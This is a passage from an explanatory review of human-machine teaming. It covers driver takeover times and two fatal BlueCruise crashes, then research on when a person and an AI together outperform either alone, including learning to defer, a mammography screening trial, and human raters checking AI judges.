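The sample has other gaps. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Of the 520 averages, only 62 came from level 2 automation and 34 from situations without a takeover request. Researchers also left participants who never responded out of the averages, although those drivers are the most likely to crash.

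### Why averages mislead

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, point out that takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses. A time budget that suits the average driver can be much too short for slower ones.

As an illustration, suppose that takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail on the slow side. Half of the drivers intervene within 2.7 seconds, but one in 100 needs about 8 seconds or more. At 72 mph, this gives:

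| Time since the request | Distance covered | Drivers who have not yet intervened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 97 m | 41% |
| 5 s | 161 m | 9% |
| 7 s | 225 m | 2% |
| 10 s | 322 m | 0.3% |

If 100,000 cars each asked their drivers to take back control once a month, about 2,100 drivers a month would not respond within 7 seconds, and about 270 of them would still not have responded after 10 seconds. Most of the 2,100 might still avoid a crash, but a manufacturer could not call either number negligible.

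Making drivers more consistent can help as much as warning them earlier. If the mean takeover time stayed at 3 seconds but the standard deviation fell to 0.75, the slowest 1% would start at about 5 seconds instead of 8. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation across 397 conditions, so a change that speeds up the average driver, such as banning handheld phones, will probably also reduce the spread.

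Neither change helps when the driver is asleep or ill. If one driver in 200 never responds, the failure rate cannot fall below 0.5%, however long the time budget. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their averages to estimate the likelihood of a crash or set a safe time budget.

### How much warning is enough?

Researchers often give distracted drivers a time budget of 7 seconds to take back control. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 papers and found that recommendations based on experiments ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. The experiments differed in drivers, speeds, traffic and the definition of a good takeover, so a fixed budget is unlikely to suit all of them.

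Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long the driver will need to take over and then add a buffer. In the experiments they compared, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the recommended time budget added another 6 seconds, so most of the budget is for what happens after the driver has touched the controls.

They also suggest that results follow an inverted U, improving as the time budget grows and then worsening when it becomes unnecessarily long. For example, drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. This curve is a hypothesis, and it combines safety with comfort and efficiency. Liang and colleagues expect safety to stay high past the peak, so the case for longer warnings is stronger than the curve suggests.

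In one of the experiments they list, by Wu and colleagues in 2024, drivers took over after 2.98 seconds on average when they had 7 seconds to do so, and after 3.08 seconds when they had 15. That left almost all of the additional 8 seconds for understanding the traffic and completing the manoeuvre.

It is unclear how well such results carry over to real roads. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers had recorded, less than half the average in Zhang and colleagues' mostly simulated sample. The drivers and situations may also have differed, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from using simulators.

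### Two crashes without a takeover request

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at night while using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free level 2 system. Three people died. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

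The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February. A Honda was stopped in the centre lane of a straight, lit stretch of motorway. Investigators could not establish why, but its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit. The Ford approached at about 75 mph in a 70 mph zone while its driver followed directions on the central screen to a charging station.

BlueCruise alerted the Ford driver to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, which killed the Honda's driver. In the last 5 seconds, the Ford driver looked at the screen three times, for 1 to 1.6 seconds each, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He later told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

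He had enough time to react. He had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds, and another driver had changed lanes to avoid it shortly before. If the Ford could brake as hard as in the earlier example, he had about 10 seconds to start braking, and about 6 seconds even after the second alert. But that alert was only a reminder to look at the road, because the car had not detected anything to warn him about.

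Eight days later in Philadelphia, a Toyota apparently broke down in the left lane of a motorway, and a second driver stopped behind it to help. At 3:16 a.m., a Ford hit the rear car at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, killing the drivers of both stopped cars.

The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment. A blood test also detected cannabis, but investigators could not tell when she had used it. Twenty-six seconds before the crash, BlueCruise alerted her to look at the road. Its monitoring system recorded her as looking ahead for all of the last 5 seconds, while its camera photographed her holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel.

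Because of her speed, she had much less time than the San Antonio driver. Drivers on the curve could see at least 160 metres ahead. At 72 mph, a driver with that view has about 3 seconds to start braking hard and still stop in time, compared with nearly 7 seconds at 45 mph. She may have had even less time, because a car ahead of her could have hidden the stopped vehicles until it swerved around them at the last moment. The driver of that car avoided them but still lost control and hit the barriers on both sides of the road.

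The NTSB determined that the probable cause in San Antonio was the driver's distraction, which stemmed from relying too much on the automation. It listed the car's failure to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the road as contributing factors. In Philadelphia, the probable cause was the driver's alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, likely from the phone. Speeding contributed, as did Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting feature properly with BlueCruise.

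Neither car issued a takeover request. The drivers' job was to watch the road, and they failed to notice the hazard. A driver with a good takeover time can still have this crash, because responding quickly doesn't help until the driver notices the hazard.

Because of the cars' design, watching the road was more important than the drivers may have realised. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control is designed not to respond to stationary vehicles, because its sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car and brake for no reason. The owner's manual does not specifically say so. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was switched on in both cars, but Ford told investigators it would not expect the current generation of that system to react to a stationary vehicle at night and at such speeds. In Philadelphia, the car detected the stopped vehicle only 0.4 seconds before hitting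 it.

### Watching the driver

BlueCruise monitors its driver with a camera on the steering column. It gives a first alert after the driver has looked away for 5 continuous seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road resets the timer. A driver could therefore keep their eyes on the road less than 4% of the time and never hear an alert. In San Antonio, the system rated the driver as attentive throughout the last 5 seconds, with medium to high confidence.

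After the Philadelphia crash, investigators put another person in the same position in the same model of car and asked him to look at a phone on top of the wheel. The car's driver-monitoring system consistently recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. It could not detect the phone, and it was not designed to detect drunkenness.

Better monitoring is possible. Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating programme, expects an alert when a driver looks away for 3 seconds, or when short glances away add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. Only a 2-second look at the road resets that count. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a system that added up his glances might well have caught him. Euro NCAP also tests whether the system detects a phone near the top of the wheel.

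NTSB wants the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, to require monitoring of this kind in all new level 2 cars. It also repeated an earlier recommendation that new vehicles detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit driving. Regulators missed the November 2024 deadline that Congress had set for a rule on impaired driving.

Ford's monitoring was not unusually poor. Older systems inferred attention from pressure on the steering wheel. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds during 37 minutes of automation use. Two American organisations that rate level 2 systems ranked BlueCruise favourably against its competitors, so the weaknesses in these crashes are likely to be common.

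Even an excellent camera can't detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about something else. The airline pilots whose minds wandered on autopilot would have passed an eye-tracking test. Some manufacturers try to keep drivers involved in other ways, such as having them share the steering with the car. The NTSB cites research in which drivers stayed more engaged when the car held its lane less precisely and let them make corrections easily. But this requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, which removes the main selling point of a hands-free system.

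### Warning earlier or stopping the car

A car can give a longer warning only if it detects the problem earlier. At 72 mph, it would have to detect the problem about 280 metres ahead to give the 8.65 seconds that Liang and colleagues' averages imply. In Philadelphia, the curve hid anything much beyond 160 metres, so even perfect sensors on the car could not have given that much notice. Zhang and colleagues suggest that vehicles could warn each other by radio. A broken-down car could then alert a car approaching around the bend, provided both had the equipment.

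A car that brakes automatically needs much less time, because it can skip most of the stages of a takeover. A new American standard, which applies to most new cars from September 2029, requires automatic braking to prevent collisions with stationary cars at up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes must activate but don't have to reduce speed by any minimum amount. Braking at these speeds could still save many lives. NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance required for a 62 mph stop. The risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76% to less than 1%.

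Horvitz's threshold for acting suggests that a car should also brake more readily when its driver is distracted. Suppose needless braking does 1 unit of harm and preventing a crash does 100 units of good. If an attentive driver would avoid 95% of these crashes anyway, automatic braking adds only 5 units of benefit, so the car should brake when it is more than 17% sure of an obstacle. If the driver is looking at a phone and would avoid none of them, the benefit is the full 100 units and the threshold falls to about 1%. Linking automatic braking to driver monitoring would still require better sensors. The Ford in Philadelphia gave its detection of the stopped car the lowest possible confidence until the moment of impact.

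BlueCruise already slows the car almost to a standstill, or stops it, if the driver ignores a series of increasingly urgent alerts. This safeguard did nothing in either crash because the monitoring system classified the drivers as attentive. Stopping can also be dangerous, because a car that halts in a motorway lane becomes the same kind of obstacle that these two Fords hit. The car needs somewhere safe to go, but the work zone in Philadelphia had no right shoulder and a left shoulder only 1.4 metres wide.

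Limiting speed is less ambitious and would have helped immediately. Ford's cars can read speed limits and adjust to them, but drivers could use BlueCruise with this feature off, and even with it on they could set a speed 20 mph above the limit. The NTSB recommends that Ford reduce this margin and prevent drivers from turning off emergency braking while using BlueCruise. At 45 mph, the Philadelphia driver would have had more time to react, the car would have been below the speeds at which its cruise control is designed to ignore stationary vehicles, and emergency braking would have been more likely to work.

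### Level 2, 3 or 4

Level 2 depends on sustained attention to a machine that rarely fails, which people do badly in research on vigilance and in aviation. This weakens the case for treating level 2 as the cautious choice because a person is always responsible for watching. That attention also speeds up drivers' responses only modestly. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, drivers of level 2 cars intervened after 1.62 seconds on average, compared with 2.15 seconds at level 3 and above.

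At level 3, drivers have to respond to an alert, and in experiments most do so within a few seconds. The car has to do much more. A level 3 car with the Fords' sensors would have hit the same stopped vehicles, and its driver would have been allowed to look away from the road. Level 3 is safer than level 2 only if the car reliably detects hazards, handles the urgent ones itself, and can stop somewhere safe when the driver doesn't respond. A car that could always do all three would be close to level 4.

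BMW and Mercedes-Benz have moved back from level 3 to level 2, but BMW did so for commercial reasons, so its decision is weak evidence about which level is safer. Buyers may prefer a level 2 system that works at 130 km/h to a level 3 system that works only in slow traffic. With the level 2 system, the driver has the harder supervisory job and must do it at a higher speed.

### The field data that is missing

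Experiments are too small to measure rare failures. If a manufacturer observes n takeovers without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that fewer than one takeover in 100,000 fails would take about 300,000 takeovers without a failure. That is far more than all the participants in Zhang and colleagues' 129 studies could provide, and only cars in everyday use produce that many.

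A useful record would include every takeover request, whether and how quickly the driver responded, and how close the car came to a collision. At level 2, the car may not issue a request, so the record would also have to include hazards that the car missed and the driver caught. These cases are harder to find, but sudden braking or steering by the driver would reveal many of them.

American crash reports fall well short of this. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later when the NTSB called. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 level 2 crashes to the regulator and Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the total. Tesla's cars automatically notify the company of most crashes and Ford's do not, so these figures do not show that Teslas are more dangerous. The reports also omit the number of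 miles driven with the automation on, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

A fair comparison would also separate the effect of automated steering from that of emergency braking, which many cars have even without automated steering. The NTSB cites a 2024 study by Cicchino, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, that tried to do this with older Nissan and BMW models. Cars with level 2 systems did not have lower crash rates than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. Those systems predate BlueCruise, and a current study would need to compare the same models on the same roads, with the automation on and off.

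Much of the necessary equipment already exists. The European Union requires new cars to record what their safety systems were doing in the 30 seconds before a crash. The United States has no such rule for level 2 systems, and in 2025 regulators dropped a plan to consider one. After the Philadelphia crash, the police and NTSB needed Ford's help just to establish that BlueCruise had been on.

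## When does a person plus a machine beat the better of the two?

Drivers may have only seconds to correct a car's mistake, but a radiologist and an AI system examining the same scan usually both have time to reach an answer. The important question is whether they do better together than either would alone.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as a team loss lower than either member's own, where a loss is a measure of error:

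L(team) < min{L(person), L(machine)}

A person and a machine together can beat the person alone much more easily than they can beat the better of the two. Steyvers and Kumar point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024) that someone who always copies a more accurate machine will do better than they would alone, which raises the question of why the person is needed.

### Opportunity and risk

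Suppose that a person and a machine judge the same 100 cases. The machine is right on 80, the person on 70, and both on 60:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 60 | 10 |
| **Person wrong** | 20 | 10 |

Relying on the person corrects a machine error in each of the 10 cases that only the person gets right, but adds an error in each of the 20 that only the machine gets right.

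A router chooses the person's or the machine's answer for each case. A perfect router fails only on the 10 cases where both are wrong, so it scores 90, 10 more than the machine. In general, a perfect router's gain over the better of the two equals the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

Now suppose that a less than perfect router picks the person on 7 of the 10 useful cases and on 9 of the 20 harmful ones. It scores 60 + 7 + 11 = 78, which is worse than the machine alone, even though it picks the person more readily when the person is right. Its gain over the machine is:

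Gain = (opportunity × share of useful cases given to the person) − (risk × share of harmful cases given to the person)

The risk here is twice the opportunity, so the router has to be more than twice as likely to pick the person on a useful case as on a harmful one. It is only about 1.6 times as likely (70% versus 45%).

The requirement gets stricter as the machine improves. Suppose the machine is right on 95 cases, the person on 70 and both on 67. Then only the person is right on 3 cases (the opportunity), and only the machine is right on 28 (the risk). To beat the machine alone, the router must be more than nine times as likely to pick the person on a case from the first group as on a case from the second. A method of combining answers that helped with one model can therefore do harm when a better model replaces it.

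How much a team could gain depends on how often both members are right on the same cases, as well as on how accurate each one is. Suppose the machine gets 80 of 100 cases right and the person gets 70. Both could be right on as few as 50 cases or as many as 70. If they always chose the correct answer when either had it, the team would score 100 with the smallest overlap, because at least one of them would be right on every case, but only 80 with the largest, because the person would never be right when the machine was wrong.

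A router can only choose between the person's answer and the machine's. A person and a machine that exchange information may also reach an answer that neither proposed at first, so a good discussion could in principle correct some cases where both started out wrong.

### Learning to defer

A designer can train the router. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) pair a classifier with a "rejector" that decides whether to use the classifier's answer or pass the case to an expert. They train the system on past cases, each with the correct answer and the expert's answer.

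The system pays for the classifier's mistakes on the cases it keeps and for the expert's mistakes on the cases it passes on. If all mistakes cost the same, the best rule is to defer when:

P(expert is right on this case) ≥ P(classifier's best answer is right on this case)

If the classifier is 85% likely to be right and the expert 90%, the system should defer to the expert. The designer can also add a penalty for using the expert's time, much as Horvitz's rule does for interrupting a user. If that penalty is a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, deferring has an expected loss of 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, compared with 0.15 for answering, so the system should answer the case itself.

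Mozannar and Sontag's method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. A classifier that sorts images into ten categories gets an eleventh output. On every training case, the method rewards the network for giving a high probability to the correct category. If the expert was right on that case, it also rewards the network for giving a high probability to "defer". In symbols, where q is the probability the network gives to each output, training minimises:

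−log q(correct answer) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log q(defer)

With enough data and a flexible enough network, the score for "defer" becomes proportional to the probability that the expert is right, and each category's score to the probability that the category is correct. Choosing the highest score then follows the best rule.

A simpler approach is to train the classifier first, estimate the expert's reliability separately, and compare the two. This can waste the classifier's limited capacity. In Mozannar and Sontag's example, the data contain two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple classifier trained on both groups does badly on both. If it is trained together with the rejector, it can specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

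The method needs a record of how this expert, or someone very similar, performed on cases whose correct answers are known. This record goes out of date if the expert improves, tires or leaves. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) extends the method to several experts who may change over time, each with their own fee. Neither version helps when nobody can establish the right answer.

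### How much their errors overlap

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) measured how far people and machines make the same mistakes. In the study, 145 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks classified the same 4,800 images. A statistical model then combined the answers in pairs and estimated each pair's correlation, or how strongly the two tended to favour or doubt the same labels on the same images.

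The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. A second opinion therefore added more new information when it came from the other kind of judge.

Steyvers and colleagues use a different test of complementarity, in which a person and a machine have to beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. Let h and m be the strength of the person's and the machine's judgement, meaning how clearly the right label stands out from the noise. If ρ is the correlation between them, and ρ′ is the correlation between two machines of strength m, the strengths of the two pairs are:

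Person and machine: √[(h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)]

Two machines: m × √[2 / (1 + ρ′)]

The stronger pair is the more accurate one. Take a machine of strength 1, with ρ at 0.4 and ρ′ at 0.7:

| Strength of the person | Person and machine | Two machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| 0.8 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 0.6 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Suppose the person's errors and the machine's have a correlation of 0.4. A person with 60% of the machine's strength still improves on the machine alone, but adding a second machine would help more. At 40%, the person adds nothing, because their relative strength equals the correlation. This matches the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that a person and a machine need similar accuracy for the mixed pair to beat two people or two machines. A lower correlation allows a larger gap in accuracy, but even with no correlation, a large enough gap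 removes the mixed pair's advantage.

Later theory supports the same conclusion. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that if the person's and the AI's errors are correlated above a certain threshold, no rule that combines their answers by confidence can beat the better of the two. The proof does not cover discussions that produce new answers. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the team can beat the better of the two only if the AI becomes good enough to help before it becomes good enough to replace the person. The more their information overlaps, the smaller the range of AI ability in which the team can do this.

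People who are less accurate than the machine can still contribute if software combines their answers with the machine's. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked neuroscientists and three versions of Llama 2, an older language model, to tell the real abstracts of neuroscience papers from copies with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate, but adding a human's answers improved every combination of models. Including a person helped much less when the researchers ignored how confident each person and model was. They had chosen test questions and models that kept the gap in accuracy small, because they expected people to add little to a far more accurate machine.

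### Why good calibration is not enough

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) shows that combining two answers by following whoever is more confident can fail, even when both parties are perfectly calibrated.

Their theorem covers yes-or-no questions on which each party gives a calibrated probability and a fixed rule turns those probabilities into an answer. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, it is less accurate than even the worst party in at least one situation. This applies, for example, to following the more confident party, averaging the probabilities, and taking a majority vote.

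A small example in the style of their proof shows why. Consider nine cases:

| Number of cases | Correct answer | Machine's probability of "yes" | Person's probability of "yes" | Answer of the more confident party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 75% | 33% | Yes |
| 6 | Yes | 75% | 100% | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | 100% | 33% | Yes |

Both the person and the machine are calibrated. The machine assigns "yes" a probability of 75% on eight cases, and six of them are "yes". The person assigns it 33% on three cases, and one is "yes". On the first two cases, the machine's probability is further from 50% than the person's, so the rule uses the machine's answer, which is wrong. The rule scores 7 out of 9, the same as the machine, while the person scores 8.

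If we add nine more cases with the roles reversed, the person gives 75% where the machine did, and the machine gives 33%. Over all 18 cases, following either party throughout scores 15, while following the more confident one in each case scores 14.

Calibration describes each party separately. The machine's 75% is accurate over all the cases where it gives that figure, but in this example the answer is always "no" when the person gives 33% for the same case. Anyone with a record of past cases could discover that pattern, but not from either party's probabilities alone.

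This suggests two ways around the theorem. If the parties' errors are independent, combining their answers can help, as when a large jury votes. Otherwise, the designer needs data on how the two parties' answers relate to each other and to the truth, which learning to defer uses.

Without either, only one form of collaboration has a guarantee under the theorem. One party makes every decision unless the other is completely certain, in which case the certain party overrides it. Peng and colleagues compare this to sports in which officials decide most questions and a machine makes the clear line calls. A calibrated party that reports 100% confidence is always right, so nothing the other knows could change the answer. The guarantee fails at 95% confidence because the party may be wrong on exactly the cases where the other disagrees.

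Real people and machines can rarely justify complete certainty, so the guarantee is hard to use outside narrow tasks. The theorem is also a worst-case result, which proves that a sensible rule will fail in some situation but not how often it will fail in practice.

### What 106 experiments found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments, which appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and measured the performance of a person alone, an AI system alone and the two together. From these they took 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. A positive number favours the team.

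On average, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two parties (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The second result varied a great deal:

| Experiments | Team compared with the better party (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 |
| Person stronger than the AI | +0.46 |
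| AI stronger than the person | −0.54 |

The difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks alone was not, since only 34 effect sizes came from them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying an idea and the AI filling in routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each answered the whole question, and the person then made the final choice.

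One study used the same interface and participant pool for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, less than the AI alone. When it was classifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%, more than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

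That is plausible, but another possible reason is that the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. When the AI was stronger, the weaker party therefore almost always had the last word, so these experiments cannot separate the effect of the person being weaker from the effect of letting that person decide. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but with four effect sizes it could easily be chance.

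Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. Keeping a person involved can still be worthwhile when the team is slightly less accurate overall, because the team might prevent a few very serious mistakes. A single accuracy score can obscure this benefit.

Most of the studies predate current AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that those from 2022–23 showed no overall gain or loss. Using more recent data, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated successor to the meta-analysis, finds that teams did worse than the better party alone (g = −0.35 across 171 effect sizes). Sánchez (2026) reviews an extreme example in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a randomised trial in which doctors scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

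One exception is described in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), where a conventional algorithm proposed how much stock to order, a language model revised the proposal, and a person made the final decision. The three together scored about 10% higher than the better of two pairs, the algorithm with the person and the algorithm with the language model.

### Whether people could learn

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the experiments gave people little chance to learn to work well with the AI. The reanalysis, first released in December 2025, covers all 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' review. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, no practice, and no feedback on which answers had been right. Only 10 papers included conditions with such feedback.

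| Condition | Team compared with the better party (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The no-free-lunch theorem helps explain why feedback matters, since feedback lets people learn how their own answers, the machine's answers and the truth are related. An explanation without feedback may only make the machine sound convincing.

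The evidence is tentative. Both intervals for feedback include zero, and the estimate for explanations with feedback comes from just 24 effect sizes. No study varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the studies that offered it may have differed in other ways. Giving feedback also requires someone to know the correct answer.

### The Swedish mammography trial

A Swedish breast cancer screening trial provides some of the best evidence that a well-designed team can improve real work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support.

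In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), an AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations meant to receive each score. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but the software initially hid the marks, and radiologists were instructed to reveal them only at the end of their reading.

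Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman for further tests. The AI separately flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
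| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Share of cancers detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings, found 29% more cancers and had almost the same number of false alarms. The last two rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The share detected is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers.

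The improvement from 73.8% to 80.5% is statistically significant, but most of it came from finding cancers that would not otherwise have been diagnosed during the follow-up period. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could be chance. Finding the additional cancers early may save lives, and most of the invasive ones were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, but some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

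It also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it did not test complementarity directly. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, compared with the Swedish team's ratio of 1.29. The gap suggests that the people contributed something, though comparing trials with different patients and software is risky.

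### Why this team succeeded

Radiologists and AI systems seem to be close in ability at breast cancer screening. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* found that an AI system set to raise as many false alarms as the first radiologist detected 68.3% of cancers, compared with the radiologist's 68.6%. According to Steyvers and colleagues' analysis, pairing a person with a machine can help most when the two are close in ability.

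Radiologists and the AI also miss different cancers, so each could catch some that the other misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the Swedish trial's version of the AI on past examinations. The AI gave its top score to 45.0% of interval cancers, which screening had missed, although some may not have been visible at the time. It gave less than its top score to 12.9% of the cancers that radiologists had found.

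The division of labour made use of these differences. The AI directed a second reader to the examinations where one was most likely to help, and a radiologist still looked at every low-scoring examination. Radiologists also dismissed most of the AI's false alarms. The AI gave 7.2% of examinations a score of 10, but radiologists recalled only 2.1% of all women. They recalled only 38.9% of the women the AI had placed in the riskiest group, even though they had been instructed to recall that group.

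Hiding the marks gave radiologists a chance to form their own view first, which should have kept their errors more independent of the AI's. The visible risk score was meant to draw their judgments toward the AI's. Hernström and colleagues wanted radiologists to be more suspicious of high-risk examinations and less suspicious of low-risk ones. This helps if the scores are accurate, but it could make a radiologist more likely to miss a cancer that the AI has scored low.

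The readers were also experienced, with 11 of the 16 reading more than 5,000 examinations a year. Follow-up tests on the women they recalled showed them whether their suspicions were right. The increase in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the AI, partly through this feedback, though chance could also explain some of the change.

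The trial tested all these features together, so it cannot show how much each one mattered. Two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, added AI to screening in other ways and found only 4–5% more cancers. They used different software, but Hernström and colleagues think the way the AI fitted into the radiologists' work may also explain the difference.

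## Do human raters still add accuracy when the AI is the better judge?

Unlike radiologists who read mammograms, people who check AI outputs for developers may work alongside an AI judge that is more accurate than they are. Three linked studies tested whether people can still improve accuracy in this situation. At Google DeepMind, sending people the cases where the AI was unsure improved fact-checking accuracy by about 1.5 points. Later experiments on a wider range of tasks found little or no gain, although people were often right when the AI was wrong.

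### A small gain in fact-checking

Jain and colleagues asked people and an AI judge to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written for users in late 2023 and early 2024. The judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, reason from them and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. They took the most common verdict as the judge's answer and the share of runs that agreed with it as the judge's confidence.

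The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The people were 475 workers hired through Prolific, an online recruitment platform. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of several raters was right on 80.6%. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority, which is still below the AI.)

The router kept the AI's verdict if its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the people's majority verdict. This gave people 280 sentences, on which they scored 71.3% and the AI scored 60.5%:

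Gain = (280 / 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

Accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, which is about 30 more correct sentences. The AI was right on about 92% of the sentences it kept.

Rating the 280 sentences took roughly 60 hours, at 5.5 ratings per sentence and about 25 ratings an hour, or about two hours for each of the 30 additional correct answers. That much work may be worthwhile for a set of test questions that a developer will use many times, but not for every reply a chatbot gives.

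The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the result looks somewhat better than it would on new sentences. However, a range of other thresholds also beat the AI, so the gain does not depend on using exactly 62%.

### Most of the possible gain goes unused

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing on logic puzzles, graduate-level science, long reading passages and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The AI judge was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) then assembled 3,957 items closer to the work of overseeing AI, such as deciding whether a message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a dangerous instruction. Their AI judges were Claude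 Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

Both teams hired people through Prolific and used the most common answer from three people as the human answer. The table compares it with the AI's:

| | Mixed tasks, GPT-5-mini | Safety tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 41.0% | 49.8% |
| Only the AI right | 27.9% | 15.5% |
| Only people right | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Neither right | 22.2% | 22.0% |
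| **AI alone** | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| **People alone** | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| **Perfect router** | 77.8% | 78.0% |

The best routers that Xu and colleagues tested scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points out of a possible 8.9. That gain may be due to chance. Xu and colleagues estimate that their experiment, with 952 test items, had only a 5.4% probability of detecting an effect this small.

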